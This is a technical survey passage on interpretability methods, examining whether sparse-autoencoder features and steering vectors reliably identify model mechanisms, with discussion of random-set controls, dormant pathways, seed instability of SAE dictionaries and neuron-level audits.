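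In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a simple geometric example to show how an edit can produce an unnatural state. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each coordinate came from a natural state. In real models, they found that SAE reconstructions and two other common kinds of edit moved activations away from the natural distribution. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a hidden pathway.

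Hidden pathways can also affect edits of the residual stream. Liu and Chen (2026) showed this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' decisions. With the pathways present, Liu and Chen trained directions to change the answer in a task about choosing "he" or "she". For the kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the successful edits worked mostly through the planted pathways. Measuring how far an edited activation lay from natural ones did not help to identify these edits. By two common measures, they were often closer to natural activations than the other successful edits were.

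The pathways were artificial, so they do not show how often such effects occur naturally. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons going outside their usual range. In an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share was about 30% on a subject-verb agreement task, but only for a method that the researchers had barred from using the normal agreement direction. Their check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual.

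*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing each edit with copying the whole residual stream at the same place. Copying the whole stream involves no training or selection, so it shows what the model itself passes on from there. If one direction has a larger effect than the whole stream, the rest of the stream must normally counteract it. In six small models, trained directions had a larger effect than the whole stream at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, a trained direction changed the output even though copying the whole stream had no clear effect, but most of these changes were small.

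The excess came largely from training the directions to have a large effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained them to match the effect of the whole-stream copy, most of the excess disappeared. Directions computed as differences between mean activations, without training, showed little or no excess. Dormant pathways are therefore less of a concern for features and directions chosen by comparing activations, such as those in the entity audit. They are more of a concern for features picked because they steer well, since searching a large dictionary for the strongest effects also favors features that have more effect when steered than they normally have in the model.

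## Would a different set of features have done as well?

Researchers who find a feature set that steers a model usually report it and stop looking. If they kept looking, they might find others that work equally well. What one can conclude from a success depends on how often unrelated sets succeed too:

odds that the model uses the set = odds before the test × P(success | used) / P(success | not used)

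Suppose a set of features that the model uses would steer it successfully 90% of the time. If 5% of unrelated sets also succeed, one success multiplies the odds that the model uses the tested set by 18. If 70% of unrelated sets succeed, it multiplies those odds by only 1.3.

The toy model in which the probability of "great" depends on u = h₂ − h₁/2 shows how two sets of features can do equally well. Adding 1 unit of praise raises u by 1, and so does subtracting 2 units of food. The two interventions share no features, yet no test of the output could distinguish them. The model uses both features, so finding a second set that works doesn't prove that the first was wrong. But steering alone can't show which feature matters more on ordinary text.

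### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For a small steering strength a, the change in the logits is approximately

a·Jv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the residual stream. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. In the toy model, v₀ could be (2, 1), because the two coordinates cancel in u. Whenever such a v₀ exists, infinitely many different vectors steer equally well.

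To test this, they built contrastive vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to these and compared the effects of the original and altered vectors on 100 prompts. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, about what chance would produce with that many prompts. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an earlier abstract of the same work, reports that the altered vectors kept 95% to 100% of the original effect.

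However, a random vector of modest length usually has little effect, so adding one to a working steering vector shouldn't change much. The experiment shows that a large part of a steering vector can have little effect, but not that an unrelated vector would steer equally well.

A second experiment, by Venkatesh and Kurapath, came closer to answering that question by comparing each contrastive vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the vectors' effects differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Two vectors with almost no effect would also give similar results, so the comparison is informative only where both clearly changed the model's output.

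*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger Qwen model, using steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet they had much the same effect, changing how independently the model acted. Half of the autonomy vector's squared length came from 48 of the SAE's 16,384 features. Treating those 48 features as the mechanism of autonomy would leave unexplained why nearly perpendicular vectors had such similar effects.

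### What each comparison rules out

A researcher can compare a feature set with several kinds of alternative. Each one removes a different possible reason for the set's success:

| If this does as well as the chosen set | then the effect doesn't depend on |
|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | the direction of the change |
| Random features from the same dictionary | which features one picks |
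| Random features that are equally active, changed by the same amount | anything about the features beyond their activity |
| Features from another training run of the SAE | the particular features of the first run |
| Features from an SAE with randomly fixed parts | everything the SAE learned in training |
| Contrastive vector or other direction found without an SAE | using an SAE at all |

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, show how much the choice of control matters. They fine-tuned three models on invented clinical notes that ended with a patient's name, identification number, phone number and email address. They looked for SAE features whose suppression would stop the models from revealing these details. They tested three layers per model and four kinds of detail, which gave 36 cases. In each case they picked the feature whose suppression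 most lowered the detail's log-probability on ten examples, and subtracted twice its contribution wherever it was active.

On 50 new examples, the edit lowered the average log-probability by at least 0.3 in 17 of the 36 cases, which would count as success by the usual standard. Lee and colleagues also required that the detail fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and that both effects be at least five times those of a random direction of the same length. Only one case passed, and three passed when the effects had to be only twice those of the random direction.

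In some of the failures, the random direction did better than the feature. For names at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the chosen feature lowered the log-probability by 2.8, compared with an average of 7.5 for the random directions. Twenty random features from the same SAE, scaled to the same size, also all had a larger effect than the chosen one.

Comparing a chosen feature only with random directions isn't enough. For names at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen feature easily beat random directions, but 14 of 20 random features beat it. Most directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions lie far from anything the model normally represents, so the model may be more sensitive to SAE directions in general. In the one case that passed, names at layer 16 of the same model, none of the 20 random features had a comparable effect. That edit also changed accuracy on medical and general exam questions by at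 most one point, while two of the failed edits lowered it by 12 to 34 points.

If r out of N random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the probability of such a good result by luck is

p = (r + 1) / (N + 1)

This gives 1/21, or about 0.05, for the case that passed, 0.71 for the one with 14 better features, and 1 for the one with 20. The formula assumes that the chosen set was a single draw, but Lee and colleagues had picked the best of several candidates, which should have given their features an advantage over the random ones. A researcher who searches a thousand sets for the strongest effect should compare the winner with the best of a thousand random sets. Ranking features by a score doesn't guarantee an advantage, though. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, partly random sets beat the ranked one.

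*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives a good example of a set that did better than matched features. When researchers steer Llama 3.3 70B off course, it sometimes interrupts itself and corrects its answer. The paper identifies 26 features associated with such corrections, and ablating them made corrections much rarer. Ablating three random sets of 26 features with matching activation statistics, on the same prompts and with the same random seeds, made corrections slightly more frequent, though not significantly so.

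Ablating the chosen features affected the quality of the first attempt about as much as ablating the random sets did, so it didn't do more general damage. With only three random sets, the lowest p-value the formula above can give is 0.25. The evidence is therefore the size of the difference and the fact that it is specific to self-correction.

### Two hundred features in Qwen

A set of features can also beat random sets by a wide margin and still do something other than what its finders intended. Vicentino, for example, searched Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, for the kind of known-name and unknown-name features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma (*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, 2026, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML). He wanted to improve the model's judgement about when to refuse a question.

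The best single feature, at layer 31, ranked a known name above an unknown one 81% of the time. A linear classifier trained on activations did so 89% of the time, and a difference in means did so 86% of the time. These differences were within the margin of error. The SAE was therefore not needed to detect familiarity, though it provided a feature that one could inspect. Steering with this feature did not affect the model's refusals.

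Vicentino then ablated the 200 top-ranked features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations from the average effect of random sets of 200. By this control alone, multi-feature steering would appear to have succeeded where steering a single feature had failed.

Next, he had a language model check whether the answers were correct. For names the model was supposed to know, the ablation raised the share of wrong answers from 62% to 77% and lowered the share of right answers from 8% to 0%. The drop in right answers accounts for only 8 of the 15 points that wrong answers gained, so the other 7 must have come from replies that were neither, presumably refusals that the ablation replaced with invented answers.

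The comparison with random sets showed only that these 200 features affected the measured behaviour far more than arbitrary features did. Refusals can fall because the model has become better at identifying the questions it can answer correctly, or because it now answers whether or not it can do so correctly. We can separate these explanations only by checking the answers, even if the effect is many standard deviations larger than that of the random sets.

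The random control may also have been easy to beat. The 200 features make up 0.3% of the dictionary, so it has about 65,000 entries. If 100 of them are active on a given token, a random set of 200 contains 0.3 active features on average, and ablating it usually changes nothing at that token. Random sets matched for activity, like those used for self-correction, would be a harder test. Vicentino contrasts his result with earlier work on much larger sets, in which random sets did as well as the chosen ones. That result would make sense if large random sets contain enough active features to do damage.

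Vicentino concludes that the intervention identifies a circuit that induces hallucinations. The evidence doesn't establish this, because removing features the model needs to recall facts would also produce invented answers. The model was right only 8% of the time before the ablation, so its accuracy could not fall much further, making it hard to tell how much knowledge it lost.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proposes another check for the same problem. If steering seems to repair a model's reasoning about one logical rule, researchers should also test it on rules the model already handles well. Suppose a model wrongly calls many valid arguments invalid. A vector that only promotes the word "valid" would raise the model's score on those arguments but lower it on arguments that are invalid. According to the paper, steering that looks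 like a repair often imposes this kind of general bias towards one label.

### The missing features

In Shukla's recovery test, also from an ICML workshop in 2026, the matching SAE feature was among a steering vector's top 20 for at most 0.4% of 950 concepts, or about four. Choosing 20 of the dictionary's 16,384 features at random for each concept would include the matching feature for about one concept.

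Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors computed directly from activations aligned with some SAE features, but mostly with features of formatting and syntax. The problem could be in the vectors, the SAE's features or the matching between the two.

The vectors are probably part of the problem. Most of Shukla's concepts come from AxBench, and *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) points out that all concepts of one genre in that benchmark, such as text or code, share the same negative examples, so their contrastive vectors have a large part in common. In the model studied there, the median cosine between two vectors of the same genre was 0.73. If each vector consists of a common part and an unrelated part of its own, a cosine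 of 0.73 means the common part makes up 73% of the squared length. The top 20 features would then mostly describe what answers of that genre have in common, which could include formatting. Subtracting the genre's average vector before the decomposition would show how much this matters.

Decomposing a steering vector adds errors, because the encoder misses the features that the vector lowers. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* found that these features made up about half of the 100 largest in each steering vector.

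Label matching may be the least reliable step. AxBench takes its concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features, and the labelled feature then counts as the right one even if its label is poor, as the set-up of *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) shows. Example texts about coffee would yield a vector for the drink, and a perfect decomposition of that vector might not contain the "coff" feature described earlier, even though that feature's label mentions coffee. The best detector of an AxBench concept was on average much better than the feature with the matching label, so such mismatches are probably common.

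The SAE may also have no suitable feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) avoids labels by comparing feature directions with vectors for 83 hand-written concepts, such as beekeeping and glassblowing, in one layer of GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those features never fired on its concept. Each vector was based on just eight positive and eight negative prompts, so the vectors were noisy and some matches may have been missed.

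Shukla's result therefore counts most clearly against relying on labels. Two additions to the test would help explain why recovery was near chance. As a positive control, the researcher could run a feature's own decoder direction through the whole procedure and check that it returns that feature. The researcher could also count the best detector on held-out texts as the right feature, whatever its label. If recovery stayed near chance after both, the cause would have to be the steering vectors or how the SAE divides up the space.

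### Training the SAE again

SAE training starts from random weights, and a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the difference by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

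When an SAE with 131,000 features was trained more than once on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared between runs. For an SAE with about 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and across nine runs, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features between runs. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a sparsity penalty, like the one described at the start, shared a larger fraction than Top-k SAEs.

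Many of the unshared features had good labels. One was labeled as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other SAE responded vaguely to fragments of words. A search of one dictionary can therefore turn up a convincing feature that another run would not have produced. If each feature had a 30% chance of recurring, independently of the others, all five features in a set would recur in about one run out of 400. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

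Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 Top-k SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. An average feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. The difference from the 30% in Llama is plausible, since the dictionaries were much smaller and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The type of SAE mattered a great deal:

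| SAE (about 60 active features per token) | Variance explained | Features recurring in at least 95% of runs | Features recurring in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Features that recur also have a larger effect on the model's predictions. The researchers compared removing stable features from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable features firing less often. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Features with a large effect on the output may therefore recur more often than average, which is somewhat encouraging for steering research.

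On a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, SAE features still received labels that predicted their firing well, but few of the features recurred across seeds. Repeating a feature search on a second SAE therefore takes fairly little effort and can catch features that only look meaningful.

### Dictionaries that hardly learned anything

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted how parts of an SAE could learn. One version kept all decoder directions at their random starting values. Another kept the encoder weights random. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or more.

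In one test, the researchers edited facts in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a mask to choose which features to copy from "Tokyo" into "Paris", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.73, and soft-frozen ones did as well or slightly better, reaching 0.78 in one setting.

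Training can still change a direction substantially while keeping its cosine with its starting value at 0.8, so this result does not show that almost any dictionary would do. Such a direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting value, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter control, and it scored 0.57 to 0.62. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would preserve every other fact. Relative to that baseline, random directions achieved between a third and a half of the improvement that trained ones did.

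That is still a lot for directions that represent nothing, but the dictionary had 73,728 of them and the mask could pick any combination, so the mask could approximate many useful edits even with random parts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. For feature sets, this means that a successful edit is weak evidence when an optimiser had a large dictionary to choose from. Running the same search on a frozen dictionary shows how much of the success comes from the search.

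### How the model responds to different directions

Researchers can also compare how a model reacts to SAE directions and to arbitrary ones. Pushing an activation a little way in a random direction usually has almost no effect on later layers, but beyond a certain point they change sharply. This may be because a model with many features in superposition has to suppress the small accidental overlaps between them. If so, a smaller push should be enough to change the later layers when it is along a direction the model uses.

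Researchers tested this in preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. They rotated the activation at the last token of a prompt in an early layer, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. They compared random directions, SAE features and contrastive vectors for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female.

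The contrastive vectors took effect at much smaller angles than the SAE features, which mostly behaved like random directions. This was true whether the experimenters chose features active on the prompt, features active on the opposite kind of text, or random features. The result also held when they added vectors without keeping the length constant, and when they measured the change in the output probabilities. In Qwen, a rotation of about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80% of the generated tokens Mandarin, so the model's internal response did correspond to a change in behaviour.

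The experimenters take this as evidence against SAEs finding the features that a model computes with. It does suggest that the model isn't specially sensitive to single decoder directions, at least in early layers. But the comparison favoured the contrastive vectors, because moving from English towards Mandarin changes everything that differs between the two languages, in the proportions found in real text, while a single feature covers one small part of that difference. A weighted sum of many features would be a fairer comparison, since it approaches the contrastive vector as more features are added. Rotating towards such sums of 1, 10 and 100 features would show how many are needed for the model to respond as strongly, with random sets of the same size as the control.

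### Different features, same subspace

Two feature sets can look entirely different and still make the same change. Suppose four directions at right angles span the part of the residual stream that matters for some behaviour. One SAE learns these four directions, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on. A second SAE learns

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½)

Each direction of the second SAE has a cosine of ±0.5 with each direction of the first, so no feature has a match at the usual threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets of four span the same space. Steering with (1, 1, 1, 1) requires all four features of the first SAE but only one feature of the second, at a strength of 2. Two researchers using different SAEs would therefore find the same vector but disagree about whether the model spreads the concept over four features or has a dedicated feature for it.

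Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the disagreement between seeds is of this kind. They built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a common plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. The 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to divide up a plane. In GPT-2, the space spanned by one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as its own.

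This is a good reply to the claim that unstable features are just noise. It is a weaker defence of feature sets, because the space is large. The effective dimension of the unstable features was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and even a random vector would have about 60% of its squared length in a space that size. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

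One can test the reply on a particular behaviour. Train two SAEs with different seeds, select a set from each by the same rule, and compute their steering vectors v₁ and v₂. Let P₁ be the projection onto the span of the first set's decoder directions. The share of the second vector that lies within that span is

‖P₁v₂‖² / ‖v₂‖²

In a space of d dimensions, k unrelated directions capture about k/d of a random vector by chance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 20 features would capture about 0.5%, so a share of 80% would be strong evidence of a common subspace. With 2,000 features, the share expected by chance is almost half, which makes the test much weaker.

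The next step is to steer separately with the common part, P₁v₂, and with the remainder to test whether the common part causes the effect, which can't be determined from geometry alone. If the common part produces nearly all of the effect and the remainder produces little, the two sets are versions of one intervention. If the remainder works just as well, the model responds to at least two separate directions. The researcher would then remove each direction from the model's activations on ordinary prompts, where it takes its natural values, to see whether the model relies on both, on only one, or on one as a backup for the other.

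When researchers choose both sets contrastively from the same texts, the sets should overlap a lot, because each approximates the same difference in mean activations. The combined vector, or the subspace the features span, may then be reproducible even when the list of features isn't. Claims about how many features represent a concept, or what each one contributes, need to remain true when the SAE is retrained.

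### Neurons as the units

A dictionary of neurons would avoid the problem of seeds, since a model's neurons are fixed once it has been trained. The usual objection is that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks are Already Clean* in October 2026. It describes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main function, often with related offshoots, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main claims at length on his blog, thezvi.

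Cammarata argues that some neurons in early models were confusing because they started by detecting one pattern and branched out to related ones, not because of superposition. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The texts that activate it would look like an arbitrary mixture to anyone who missed the connection.

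Some researchers at OpenAI called the work a historic breakthrough, but several interpretability specialists were much less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz considers it a solid contribution that its admirers oversold, and he notes that the 90% isn't directly comparable with the far lower figures from earlier work. Looking hard for a unifying description is also risky, because a persistent reader can find some connection between almost any group of texts. A fair test would use the description to predict which new texts activate the neuron, and would apply the same search to random mixtures of neurons.

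Even if most neurons are interpretable, they may not be the most convenient units for explaining a behaviour. In their agreement circuits for Gemma 2 2B, Marks and colleagues needed about 100 times as many neurons as SAE features to reproduce the same share of the behaviour. Neurons are also in the MLPs, whereas most feature steering changes the residual stream. Researchers could still steer with a set of neurons chosen for the same contrast and compare it with a set of SAE features that changes the output by the same amount.
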